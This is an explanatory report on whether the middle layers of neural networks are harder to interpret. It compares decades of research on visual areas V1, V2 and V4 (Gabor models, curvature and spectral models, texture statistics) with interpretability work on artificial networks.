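# Are the middle layers of neural networks harder to interpret? Evidence from visual cortex and from artificial networks

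## The question, the visual areas and the meaning of an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network do. Such a network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and each unit's output depends on the outputs of units in earlier layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections automatically, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each unit responds to. Neuroscientists have faced a similar task in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys since the late 1950s. They had early success in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where many cells respond to edges and bars at a particular orientation, and a short formula describes much of what those cells do. According to *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), no comparably general framework exists for the areas beyond V1,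 including V2 and V4.

Artificial networks also have intermediate layers, far from both input and output, and people who study them may run into whatever slowed the study of V2 and V4. Or the difficulty may have come from microelectrodes and short recording sessions, which aren't a constraint when the network runs on a computer. Because both fields use the word "neuron", this report calls the biological neuron a cell and the artificial one a unit.

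### One photograph in cortex and in a network

Suppose a macaque looks at a photograph of a teapot on a wooden table. Signals leave the retina, pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) and reach V1, then V2, V4 and finally the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Every cell on this route has a receptive field, the part of the image that can change the cell's response. In the LGN the fields are small and round, and a cell might respond to a bright glint surrounded by darker glaze. A V1 cell whose field falls on the edge of the spout responds if the edge runs at a particular angle. Many V2 cells respond to textures such as the wood grain, and many V4 cells respond to parts of an outline, such as the curved tip of the spout. Some IT cells respond to complex shapes, of which faces are the best-known example.

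Kreiman (2018), in *Adventures into terra incognita*, gives mean delays between a flash and the response of 66 milliseconds in V1, 82 in V2 and 104 in V4. Receptive fields grow along the way, from less than one degree of visual angle to several degrees and sometimes tens of degrees. The sequence is only approximate. Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim (2020), in *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4*, report delays ranging from 25 to 200 milliseconds among 276 V4 cells. The part of V4 that represents the centre of gaze gets some input directly from V1. V4 also sends signals back to V1 and V2, and has robust connections with 21 areas in all.

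A convolutional network, a common type of artificial vision network, can be trained to label pictures. It receives the same photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers in one small patch by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the total if it is positive. Other units apply the same weights at the other positions in the image. After training, many of these first-layer weight patterns look like small oriented stripes, so a row of units becomes active along the edge of the spout. Units in the second layer process the first layer's outputs in the same way. Each further layer draws on a larger part of the image, much as receptive fields grow in cortex, until the last layer produces one score for each possible label, including "teapot".

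The first and last layers of a network are easier to interpret in some ways than the middle ones. First-layer weights attach directly to pixels, so one can view them as a picture. Last-layer units have names because the designers chose their labels. A unit in layer eight of fifteen has neither advantage, because its weights attach to other units that also need explaining and no one gave it a name. Mid-level cortex is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Kreiman's title refers to the stretch between V1 and the highest parts of IT, where the functions of the cells "are only beginning to be deciphered".

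### What success looked like in V1

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in cat cortex in 1958. Stephen Kuffler, who headed their laboratory, had shown that small spots of light work well as stimuli for the cells that carry signals out of the retina. Hubel and Wiesel therefore used spots too, but for about a month the cortical cells hardly responded. Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that they had recorded from one cell for three or four hours without success when it suddenly fired rapidly as they slid in a glass slide carrying a black dot. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded to that line within one narrow range of orientations.

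In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) went on to map receptive fields systematically. They recorded from forty anaesthetised cats facing a screen and drew each cell's field on paper, separately for each eye. They sorted the cells into kinds, including simple and complex cells. A simple cell has a field in which parallel straight lines separate regions where light raises the firing rate from regions where light lowers it. The map shows which stimulus works best (a slit, a dark bar or an edge) and exactly where to put it. Light over the whole field has no effect, and neither does a line at right angles to the best one. A complex cell also requires a particular orientation but responds about equally wherever in its field the line falls.

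These two kinds of cell illustrate a pair of terms that recur in all later work on the pathway. Selectivity means responding to some patterns and not to others; tolerance means keeping that preference when position, size or other details change. A complex cell has the selectivity of a simple cell and more tolerance of position. (Cells do not literally prefer anything, as Kreiman points out. They fire when their combined input passes a threshold, and "preference" is shorthand for the images that make this happen.)

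Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how such cells might arise. A simple cell that adds up the outputs of several LGN cells whose round fields lie along a line would respond to a bar on that line. A complex cell that adds up the outputs of several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly shifted fields would respond to the bar at any of those positions. So a few wiring rules would explain both the preference for an orientation and the tolerance to changes in position. The rules were incomplete, because about half of complex cells respond much better to movement in one direction than in the opposite one, and Hubel doubted that simple cells feeding into complex cells could explain that.

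The formula that neuroscientists later adopted for the simple cell's field is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope. It gives the weight that the cell assigns to light at each point (x, y) of the image:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

where x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

Eight numbers fix the whole pattern.

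- x₀ and y₀ place the centre of the field in the image.
- θ rotates the pattern. The wave varies along the direction θ, so the stripes, and the bar that drives the cell best, run at right angles to it.
- f is the spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree. At f = 2, one bright stripe is a quarter of a degree wide.
- φ, the phase, slides the stripes under the envelope. With φ = 0 a bright stripe sits in the middle and the cell responds to a bright bar; with φ at 90 degrees a bright and a dark region meet in the middle and it responds to an edge.
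- σ₁ sets how far the envelope reaches across the stripes, and therefore how many of them there are. σ₂ sets how far it reaches along them, and longer stripes make the cell stricter about orientation.
- A is the overall strength.

To predict a cell's response, we multiply the image by g point by point and add up the products to get a total, u. In the version set out in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a simple cell's firing rate is u² if u is positive and zero otherwise. A complex cell's rate is u₁² + u₂², where u₁ and u₂ are the totals from two Gabor filters that differ only in phase, by 90 degrees. When a bar moves a little, one squared total falls as the other rises, so their sum stays roughly the same and the predicted response tolerates the change in position. The formula also produces a tuning curve, the graph of response against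 one controlled property of the stimulus, such as orientation.

Why should V1 contain cells like this? Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) start from an old assumption, that sensory cells adapt to the signals they receive, over evolution as well as within a lifetime. Sparse coding turns the assumption into a calculation. Treat a patch of a photograph, I, as a sum of elements b₁, b₂ and so on from a dictionary, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ. Then look for the dictionary and the activities that make the following quantity as small as possible over a great many patches:

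E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢ bᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The first term, summed over pixels, is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The elements must keep a fixed size so that the activities cannot shrink merely because the elements grow. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field ran a calculation of this kind on natural images, and the resulting dictionary consisted largely of small oriented stripes resembling Gabor functions, although they had not built orientation into the calculation. The stripes probably emerged because photographs are full of edges, and one oriented element can account for a stretch of edge that would take many active elements in a dictionary of single dots.

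By the end of the 1990s, researchers had a formula for V1, a plausible wiring scheme and a reason for the formula. It's hard to name another part of cortex with all three. The reason was that oriented filters are an economical way to encode photographs, but this leaves open whether cortex arrives at them by any such optimisation. Interpretability researchers later borrowed the same trade-off between error and activity for the sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down the activity inside language models.

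### How much of V1 the standard account leaves out

In a lecture with Wiesel in the late 1970s, Hubel said that V1 was "in broad outline, understood". By his own account, he said this partly as a joke, to tempt fate. But within a few years, his laboratory and Anita Hendrickson's independently found that staining monkey V1 for an enzyme revealed a regular pattern of dark blobs. The cells inside the blobs were not selective for orientation.

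Olshausen and Field, whose calculation had given the oriented filters their rationale, made a more general criticism. Olshausen set out the arithmetic in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides from 2004. An electrode picks up cells with large electrical signals and high firing rates, and an experimenter tends to keep the ones that respond to the stimuli being used. Olshausen estimated that experiments miss 50 to 60 per cent of V1 cells because of low firing rates alone, and another 5 to 10 per cent each because of small signals and unresponsiveness. Because these groups overlap somewhat, about 40 per cent of the population is adequately sampled. In that 40 per cent, the models of the day accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that 12 to 16 per cent of V1 was understood.

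Biased sampling was one of five problems on their list. The others were stimuli chosen because they suit simple models, theories built around the data that fit them, poor predictions for natural scenes, and the influence of surrounding cells and context. That influence could be large, because less than 5 per cent of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer comes from the LGN, and most of the rest comes from within cortex. A model that treats a V1 cell as a filter on the image leaves out most of that input.

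The 85 per cent figure deserves some caution. It counts every unrecorded cell as completely unexplained, though many may turn out to be oriented filters that seldom fire, and the sampling estimate rests on assumptions about typical firing rates. The gap in prediction has firmer support. Carandini and colleagues describe a study of cat V1 in which a fitted model of complex cells predicted the preferred orientation to within 3.6 degrees on average. For monkeys watching simulated natural vision, their best estimate is that conventional models predict about 40 per cent of the explainable variance, which is the part of the variation in a cell's responses that repeats when the same images are shown again. A perfect model would predict all of it. The standard account therefore predicts responses to gratings and bars very well, but responses to natural scenes rather badly.

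The Gabor function also does not fully describe the shape of the filters. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* compared two models of macaque V1 cells, one built on Gabor wavelets and one on a learned dictionary with more varied shapes. The model with the learned dictionary predicted the cells' responses much better, and the improvement was larger for cells already known to respond to complex patterns.

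All this lowers the standard that V2 and V4 have to meet. Carandini and colleagues put the comparable figure for V4 at about 10 per cent of explainable variance, based on preliminary, unpublished work by Jack Gallant, a co-author. That model did not cover the time course of the response, so some of the difference from V1 comes from the method. They concluded that in V4 "most of the knowable is still unknown". Even so, the difference between 40 per cent for V1 and 10 per cent for V4 is one of degree, and it is smaller than the usual story of a solved V1 and a baffling V4 suggests.

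### Four things people mean by explaining a cell

Researchers disagree about what neuroscience has achieved partly because they use "explain" for at least four different accomplishments. How well V1 has been explained depends on which one is meant.

| Sense | What the researcher can do | How V1 stands |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Calculate the response to an image the cell has never met | Good for bars and gratings, partial for natural scenes |
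| Description | Say in a few words which images drive the cell | Good for many cells: "a bar at 45 degrees, just here" |
| Mechanism | Derive the response from the cell's inputs and connections | A plausible scheme since 1962, incomplete in detail |
| Use | Say what later stages do with the response | Open to dispute |

Carandini and colleagues treat prediction as the ultimate test of understanding. In their view, we will understand the visual system only when we can calculate how its cells will respond to any image, including natural scenes. They distinguish what a cell computes from how its biology produces the response, and they think a good answer to one question helps with the other. Lad and colleagues want more than prediction. They work with digital twins, which are networks fitted to recorded cells that can predict responses to images the animal never saw. Such a model may predict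 a V4 cell's responses accurately and still be as hard to understand as the cell. They think the cell is explained only when someone can state briefly what it responds to and check that statement against new images.

Kreiman questions that demand. Investigators look for explanations in colloquial terms such as orientation or curvature, but a cell's behaviour need not fit a short English phrase. A cell may respond to a blend of shape and texture that is much easier to describe accurately with a mathematical function than with a sentence. If so, researchers could fully explain V4 in the sense of predicting its responses, but never be able to put into words what its cells respond to.

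Use is the sense of explanation that people most often skip. Knowing what drives a cell does not tell us what the cell is for. In his part of the 2005 review, Olshausen objected to the description of V1 cells as edge detectors. He argued that filters like these had never picked out even the simple outline of an object, and that it was unclear whether such an outline would be of any use to the rest of the brain.

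The distinction matters a great deal when comparing visual cortex with artificial networks. Anyone with an artificial network can run it on a new image and read off a unit's exact output. The mechanism is also available in raw form, because every weight is recorded, but a list of a million weights is hardly an explanation. Researchers can also test directly, if crudely, whether a unit is used by switching it off and measuring the effect on later layers. It is still difficult to compress all this into something a person can understand. A failure to predict V4 cells therefore has no obvious counterpart in an artificial network, but a failure to describe them might well have one.

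### The argument for a stall

People usually argue by analogy that intermediate layers will be hard to interpret. The full argument, including the steps that the analogy leaves implicit, is roughly as follows.

1. In V1, researchers found short descriptions that cover much of what many cells do.
2. In V2 and V4, decades of work with similar methods have produced no description of comparable simplicity and generality.
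3. The difference comes from what mid-level cells compute. Poor instruments and short experiments do not account for it.
4. Intermediate layers of artificial networks compute things that are hard to describe for the same reason.
5. The extra access that researchers have to artificial networks does not remove that reason.
6. So people who interpret artificial networks should expect early success near the input and then a stall in the middle.

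The conclusion needs all five premises. The first two are historical, and both are true with qualifications. V1 is less of a success than the textbooks suggest, and a great deal is known about V2 and V4 even without a unifying formula. The fourth and fifth are about artificial networks, and people who accept all the claims about cortex can still disagree about them. The argument depends most on the third premise. Judging it requires knowing why V2 and V4 were difficult, and there are at least five possible causes, which may well have acted together.

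- There was too little data. Kreiman gives a small example. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each black or white, has 2²⁵ versions, about 34 million. At a tenth of a second each they would take more than five weeks to show, and an ordinary electrode holds a cell for a couple of hours. For 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey, Olshausen puts the number of patches above 10¹⁰⁰. V1 experimenters faced the same numbers, but a V1 cell depends on few enough things that a small sample goes a long way. If shortage of data was the main cause, artificial networks should largely escape it, since a unit can process millions of images and never tires.

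- Experimenters chose the wrong stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel spent weeks showing spots to cells that respond to lines, and an accident with a slide rescued them. V4 has far more ways to guess wrong. Carandini and colleagues say it could become hopeless to characterise cells beyond V1 with gratings, at least before anyone has explored more widely with natural images. On an artificial network researchers can search for effective images automatically, which reduces this problem without abolishing it: a search finds what drives a unit hardest and may miss what the unit does on ordinary pictures.

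- There are no words for the features. This is Kreiman's suggestion about blends of shape and texture. It would carry over to artificial networks almost unchanged, because the shortage is in human vocabulary and better access to the units does nothing to fix it.

- Several features share one cell. In artificial networks the name for this is a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things, say cat faces and the fronts of cars. "Apparently" belongs in the definition, because an observer may have missed what the things have in common. Superposition is a hypothesis about where such units come from: a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern across many units and letting the patterns overlap. The overlaps do little damage as long as few features are active at once. If superposition holds, the single unit is the wrong thing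 to interpret, and one should look for the patterns instead. Whether V4 cells are polysemantic in this sense is a separate matter. Pasupathy and colleagues describe V4 responses as tuned to form, texture, colour and depth together, and a cell that responds to red convex corners has one complicated preference, which is different from having two unrelated ones.

- Responses depend on context. A cell's response to the same patch of image can change with what surrounds the patch or with what the animal is attending to. Surroundings matter even in V1: in recordings by James Knierim and David Van Essen, which Olshausen reproduces, a textured background reduced the responses of 122 V1 cells by 34 per cent on average. Attention has a stronger effect in V4 than in V1, according to Kreiman, and work that Carandini and colleagues review found that it alters the orientation and spatial frequency tuning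 of V4 cells as well as the strength of their responses. A single tuning curve cannot describe a cell whose tuning shifts with the task. In a plain convolutional network signals run only forwards, so the image fixes every response, and the experimenter can hold it constant or change it one pixel at a time. A language model is a less comfortable case, since what a unit does at one word can depend on everything that came before it.

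## Experiments with designed stimuli in V2 and V4

### The slowdown after V1

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow argued that describing what single nerve cells do, and how they influence each other, would be enough to understand how the nervous system functions. The evidence seemed to support him. Hubel and Wiesel had found simple and complex cells, and Charles Gross and colleagues had just reported cells in IT that responded to hands. The theorist David Marr was excited at first too, but he recalled in *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, that the dramatic discoveries then stopped. Hubel and Wiesel turned to anatomy and Barlow to the psychology of perception, and nobody had worked out what visual cortex was for.

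Marr thought that physiologists were describing cells without explaining them. A recording from a hand cell shows that such cells exist, but it doesn't explain why a brain would need one or how to build one from simple and complex cells. His test for understanding the hand cell was whether someone could program a computer to do the same job, and at the time nobody could.

Thirty years later, Edelman (2012) made much the same complaint in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, a tribute to Marr's book, writing that Hubel and Wiesel's findings had led to "a flood of data, but little understanding of general principles of vision". Edelman blamed the artificial displays that most laboratories used, and above all the habit of recording from the brain without a clear idea of the function under study. Edelman also thought that no single list of the objects in a scene is correct, so what a visual system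 needs to extract depends on what the animal is trying to do.

Neither was writing specifically about V2 and V4, and Marr's complaint also applies to V1. But his complaint suggests another possible cause of the difficulty, besides scarce data, poor stimuli, missing words, shared cells and context. Researchers may have had no theory of what mid-level areas are for, and therefore no principled way to choose what to show them. For V4 they relied on educated guesses, several of which worked to some extent.

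### Rings, spokes and parallel stripes

The usual test pattern for a V1 cell is a grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly in one direction. Researchers call it Cartesian because the stripes follow straight-line coordinates. Jack Gallant and colleagues made polar and hyperbolic gratings. The polar gratings form rings when brightness depends on the distance from the centre, and spokes when it depends on the angle around the centre. In the hyperbolic gratings, the stripes curve away from the centre in four directions.

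*Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and Cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex* (1993) reports on 118 V4 cells. Sixteen per cent responded significantly more to polar or hyperbolic gratings than to Cartesian (straight-striped) ones, and only 8 per cent significantly preferred the Cartesian gratings. Rings were the most common preferred stimulus. A small enough piece of a ring looks like a straight stripe, so a cell that responds more to the whole ring than to any set of straight stripes is presumably combining different orientations from different places, which a standard V1 cell does not do.

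However, about three-quarters of the cells had no significant preference for either class, so these results don't show that V4 is an area of ring detectors. A cell without a preference might be unselective, or it might be selective for some patterns from each class, and comparing the classes cannot distinguish these possibilities. In *Neural responses to polar, hyperbolic, and Cartesian gratings*, Gallant et al. (1996) tested the same stimuli on another 103 V4 cells, this time in anaesthetised macaques.

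In *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas* (2007), Jay Hegdé and David Van Essen compared V2 and V4 by showing awake monkeys matched sets of bars, angles, intersections, arcs and both kinds of grating, all scaled to the cell's receptive field. Every shape characteristic they tested substantially changed the responses in both areas. This makes it hard to identify a single property that V4 responds to, because almost any reasonable choice of property will produce a positive result.

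### Curvature around an outline

The best-known account of V4 came from experiments with closed outlines. In *Shape Representation in Area V4*, Pasupathy and Connor (2001) built 366 shapes by systematically combining convex (outward-bulging) and concave (inward-denting) pieces of boundary, and recorded how 109 V4 cells responded to them. They had selected these cells because preliminary tests suggested sensitivity to complex shape, so the results don't show how common such cells are in V4.

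Many of these cells responded whenever the outline had a particular curvature at a particular place around the object. In their review, Pasupathy and colleagues describe one cell that responded to shapes with a fairly sharp bulge at the upper right, but only weakly if the bulge was broad. Another responded to shapes with a dent at the top.

The model treats a shape as a list of boundary pieces. Each piece i has a curvature cᵢ and an angular position aᵢ, which is its direction from the centre of the shape. In its usual form the predicted response is

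r = k · maxᵢ { exp[−(cᵢ − c₀)²/2σ_c²] · exp[−(aᵢ − a₀)²/2σ_a²] }

Here c₀ and a₀ are the cell's preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how far a piece can differ from these values before the response falls off, and k is the highest firing rate. Each exponential is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1. Because the model multiplies the Gaussians, a piece must have roughly the right curvature and position to produce a strong response. The model takes the maximum over pieces, so the best-matching piece alone determines the response.

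Suppose curvature runs from −1 for a sharp dent, through 0 for a straight edge, to 1 for a sharp point. Take an invented cell like the first example, with c₀ = 1, σ_c = 0.3, a₀ = 45 degrees (the upper right), σ_a = 30 degrees and k = 40 spikes per second. We show it a teardrop, which has one sharp point and a gentle curvature of 0.2 everywhere else.

- With the point at the upper right, both Gaussians equal 1 and the prediction is 40 spikes per second.
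- Turning the teardrop by 30 degrees puts the point one σ_a away. The position term drops to 0.61 and the prediction to 24.
- Turning it by half a circle leaves only the rounded side at the upper right. Its curvature is 0.8 too low, so the curvature term is 0.03 and the prediction is about 1.
- A different shape with a moderate bulge at the upper right, of curvature 0.5, gives a curvature term of 0.25 and a prediction of 10.

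This model is about as close as research on V4 has come to the formula for V1. It uses five numbers per cell, each with a plain meaning, and the result can be put into words, such as "a sharp point at the upper right of the object". Pasupathy and colleagues report that the model accounts well for both of their example cells.

Experiments also favour this interpretation over two simpler ones. If the cell just had a sensitive spot at the upper right of its receptive field and responded to anything there, its preferred rotation of a shape should change as the shape moved within the field. When experimenters tested one cell this way, moving the shape off-centre weakened the responses, but the preferred rotation stayed the same, and the review describes this as typical of V4. If the cell instead detected a corner, a conjunction of two edge orientations, and ignored the rest of the object, it should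 respond equally to a bulge and a dent with the same local contour. One cell in the review responded strongly to a dent on the right of a shape but weakly to a bulge on the left with an identical piece of contour.

The third test used overlapping discs. When a blue disc covers part of an orange one, the visible orange region is a crescent whose sharp corners come from the overlap, not from the orange object's true shape. Many V4 cells that responded to a sharp corner on a real crescent stopped responding when the corner came from an overlap. Pasupathy and colleagues take this as evidence that V4 cells encode the shape of objects, not just contours in the image.

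These results make the curvature model harder to apply. Its formula requires a list of boundary pieces and a centre, which an experimenter who draws an isolated shape already has. For a photograph of a teapot on a wooden table, someone would first have to decide which edges belong to the teapot, which come from an overlap and where the centre is. Making those decisions is a large part of what the visual pathway has to do. The model therefore describes a cell's response to a shape once some other process has found the shape.

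### A spectral account of the same cells

David, Hayden and Gallant (2006), in *Spectral Receptive Field Properties Explain Shape Selectivity in Area V4*, objected that most experiments on V4 had used "small, idiosyncratic stimulus sets" and that no single model covered their disparate results. They proposed one that could, in principle, predict the response to any image. Every image is a sum of straight gratings that differ in orientation, spatial frequency and phase (where the stripes fall). The power spectrum P lists how strong each orientation θ and frequency f is, and leaves the phases out. A spectral receptive field assigns a weight w to each entry. In its simplest form the model is

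r = b + Σ w(f, θ) · P(f, θ)

where b is a baseline and the sum runs over all orientations and frequencies.

In this model, a cell with positive weights on many orientations will respond more to rings than to parallel stripes, because a set of rings contains every orientation. A sharp point has two straight sides, so its spectrum is strong at two orientations, and a cell with positive weights on both will respond to it. The same weights could therefore produce a preference for rings in one laboratory and for curved outlines in another. Moving a pattern within the field changes only the phases, so the model tolerates changes in position without any added mechanism. It needs no outline or centre, and researchers can apply it directly to photographs.

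Leaving out the phases also makes the spectral model unable to distinguish an image from the same image rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation changes only the phases of the image's gratings, not their orientations or frequencies. The model must therefore predict the same response to a teardrop pointing to the upper right and one pointing to the lower left. For the invented cell above, the curvature model predicts 40 spikes per second in one case and about 1 in the other. Pasupathy and colleagues show a real V4 cell with narrow tuning for rotation, which responded best when a sharp bulge pointed to the lower left. The spectral model would predict a second, equal peak for that cell at the upper right.

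So the spectral account cannot be complete for cells like this, although it may describe many others. It also has the advantage of covering images for which the curvature model makes no prediction. Oleskiw et al. (2014) still described the basic dimensions of V4 as not firmly established, half a century after orientation and spatial frequency had begun to serve as those dimensions in V1.

### How several partial accounts can fit one area

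Suppose a cell responds best to a sharp red point at the upper right of an object slightly nearer than whatever the animal is looking at. A laboratory that compares gratings may find that the cell prefers rings to stripes, because rings contain curves. A laboratory that varies outlines will find tuning for curvature. Laboratories that vary colour or depth will call it a colour cell or a depth cell. Each tuning curve would be correct for the property the laboratory varied, with the other properties held at whatever values it happened to choose.

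Real V4 cells combine properties in this way. Many respond more to solid shapes than to flat ones, a preference that no set of flat outlines could have revealed. Parker's *Intermediate level cortical areas and the multiple roles of area V4* reviews other evidence on depth. As a group, V4 cells favour surfaces nearer than the point of fixation. Some are sensitive to the tilt of a line in three dimensions, and some respond to the depth of a central patch relative to its surroundings. Early recordings also found that many single V4 cells carry information about both colour and spatial pattern.

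Experimenters could try to vary every property at once. For example, they might choose eight values for each property and show every combination five times to average out the noise, at a rate of three images a second.

| Properties varied together | Images in the full grid | Recording time for one cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 512 | 14 minutes |
| 4 | 4,096 | 1.9 hours |
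| 5 | 32,768 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 262,144 | 121 hours |

A couple of hours per cell is enough to vary about four properties together, but curvature, angular position, size, colour, texture and depth already make six. Showing Pasupathy and Connor's 366 shapes at the same rate would take about ten minutes, so a study of that size is feasible, but it has to leave most properties untested.

The table overstates the number of images needed if all six properties combine as in the curvature model, which multiplies one term for each property. An experimenter could then start from an image that drives the cell and vary one property at a time, which takes 48 images and 80 seconds. V1 experimenters do something similar. A Gabor filter also has several adjustable numbers, but once a bar drives the cell, the experimenter can adjust the bar's position, angle and width in turn.

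The shortcut depends on finding an image that makes the cell respond. Suppose a cell responds only when each of the six properties has one of two suitable values out of eight. A random image meets all six conditions with probability (1/4)⁶, or one in 4,096. At three images a second, that's one response about every 23 minutes, and the experimenter may well give up on the cell before then. The shortcut also fails if the properties interact, for instance if a cell prefers sharp points on red objects and gentle curves on green ones. Ruling that out requires testing at least some of the combinations.

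Scarce data therefore explains much of why accounts of V4 are fragmentary. It explains less well why nobody found a simple formula that makes most of the combinations unnecessary, as the Gabor function does for V1. Such a formula may not exist, or researchers may have been varying the wrong properties. The work on V2 gives an example of the second possibility.

### Textures in V2

V2 was, if anything, more puzzling than V4. It gets most of its input from V1, and its receptive fields are about twice as large, but its cells' responses to gratings, curves and many other artificial patterns differed only modestly from those of V1 cells. A group at New York University made more progress with a method from computer graphics. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli had developed a set of measurements that capture the look of a texture, such as bark or pebbles, well enough for a computer to produce new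 images of the same texture. The measurements start from filters resembling V1 cells, so they are a reasonable guess at what an area that receives V1's output might compute.

*Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2* (Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure for a greyscale photograph of 320 by 320 pixels.

1. Pass the photograph through 16 kinds of filter, covering four orientations at four scales. Each gives a map of its response at every position.
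2. For each filter, keep the plain response l, which resembles a simple cell. Also compute the magnitude m = √(l² + h²), where h is the response of a partner filter whose phase differs by 90 degrees. This is the square root of the complex-cell formula for V1.
3. Multiply pairs of responses. For both kinds of map, multiply the value at each position by the values of the same filter at nearby positions, within a 7 by 7 neighbourhood. For the magnitudes, also multiply across different orientations and across different scales. A further set of products compares the phases of the plain responses at neighbouring scales.
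4. Average each product over the whole image.
5. Add the average magnitude for each filter and some statistics of the pixels themselves, such as whether their brightness is skewed towards dark or light.

For magnitudes, the quantity in steps 3 and 4 is

C(p, q, d) = (1/N) Σₓ m_p(x) · m_q(x + d)

where p and q are two filters, d is the offset between the positions and N is the number of positions. In wood grain, a filter that responds strongly at one place will usually respond strongly a little further along the same line, so C is large for offsets in that direction. At a sharp edge, fine and coarse filters respond at the same place, which makes C large across scales.

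The program makes a new texture by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the image has the same statistics as the photograph. Different starting noise gives a different image. All the images made from one photograph form a family that looks like the same material, but their details are in different places.

To make the control images, the program splits the photograph into its component gratings, shuffles their phases at random and adds them together again. The result is noise that looks like patterned fog. It has the same amount of every orientation and spatial frequency as the original, but lacks the original's correlations between filter responses. If a cell responds more to the texture than to this noise, the amount of energy at each orientation and frequency cannot explain the difference.

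The group recorded from 102 V1 cells and 103 V2 cells in 13 anaesthetised macaques. The stimuli were 15 families of 15 images each and an equal number of noise images. Each image appeared 20 times for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank of the same length, so the 9,000 presentations took half an hour per cell.

Their first analysis, published in 2013, compared the strength of responses to texture and noise. They subtracted the response to noise from the response to texture and divided by the sum of the two, so a cell that fired 24 spikes per second to textures and 16 to noise would score 0.2. The average score was close to zero in V1 for most of the response, but clearly positive in V2 soon after the cells began to fire. In V2, 63 per cent of cells responded significantly more to textures, against 15 per cent in V1. Brain scans of three people showed the same difference between the areas.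 The textures that human volunteers could most easily tell from noise also tended to raise V2 responses most in the monkeys (a correlation of 0.62 across the 15 families), while V1 responses showed no significant relationship of this kind.

Ziemba and colleagues then used the same recordings to measure which differences between images affected the cells' firing. They divided the variation in each cell's firing into a part due to differences between families and a part due to differences between images of the same family. The typical ratio of the first part to the second was 0.4 in V1 and 0.63 in V2, so even V2 cells usually varied more within a family than between families. Only 29 per cent of V2 cells and 16 per cent of V1 cells varied more between families.

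The difference was easier to see in groups of cells. The researchers wrote a program that used the responses of up to 100 cells to identify what the monkey had seen. The program was better at picking out one of 15 images from the same family when it used V1 cells, and better at identifying the family of an image new to it when it used V2 cells. As a group, V2 cells were thus more selective for the kind of texture and more tolerant of changes in where its details fell. V2's larger receptive fields contribute to this because they average over more of the texture, but V2's advantage remained when the researchers matched the two areas for field size and removed the simple cells.

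To find which statistics were responsible, they also measured how well the cells' responses distinguished each pair of families. Differences in the energy at each orientation and frequency predicted V1's performance well, with a correlation of 0.70, and V2's only slightly less well. But these differences predicted little of V2's advantage over V1. Differences in the remaining statistics, mostly the coincidences between magnitudes, predicted that advantage with a correlation of 0.61.

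This is probably the clearest success beyond V1 among the experiments with designed stimuli. It found a property that separates V2 from V1, related it to a plausible operation on V1's output, and connected it to what people see. V2 cells had looked rather uninteresting for decades before researchers tested them with the right images. Anyone who concluded in 2010 that V2 was beyond simple description would have been at least partly wrong. The 2013 result came from recording one cell at a time with microelectrodes, so the instruments had hardly changed.

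### What the texture work leaves open about single cells

The texture statistics succeed mainly in describing populations of V2 cells, but the experiments do not show precisely which coincidences drive any one cell. The products of magnitudes within the 7 by 7 neighbourhood alone come to 400 numbers (25 distinct offsets for each of 16 filters), and the 15 texture families sample only 15 points in that space. Ziemba and colleagues acknowledge that the space of statistics is too large for them to describe the selectivity of individual cells thoroughly. The curvature model describes each V4 cell with five numbers, but it applies only to isolated shapes, whereas the texture statistics apply to whole photographs.

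The preference is also weaker in single cells than the averages might suggest. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, trained two monkeys to judge whether an image looked more like natural texture or more like noise, and recorded from V1 and V2 during the task. Individual cells in both areas carried much less information about the answer than the monkeys' choices did, though V2 cells came significantly closer, especially those that preferred textures. The monkeys must have pooled signals from many cells or relied on later areas.

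Image size also affects how strongly V2 cells prefer texture. In *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018) report that most cells had only a modest preference when the image was a small patch, and that the preference grew as the patch spread beyond the usual receptive field. A description that covers only the receptive field would miss part of the effect.

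*Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* built model V2 cells as weighted sums of the V1 cells that feed into them. On average, the model cells responded more to textures than V1 cells did, which suggests that feedforward signals from V1 are enough to produce V2's preference for textures. But reproducing an average preference is easier than deriving the selectivity of a particular cell. In *Mapping models of V1 and V2 selectivity with local spectral reverse correlation*, Oleskiw, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) wrote that it was still unknown how V2 cells build their selectivity from V1's simpler signals, and proposed fitting two-layer models to find out.

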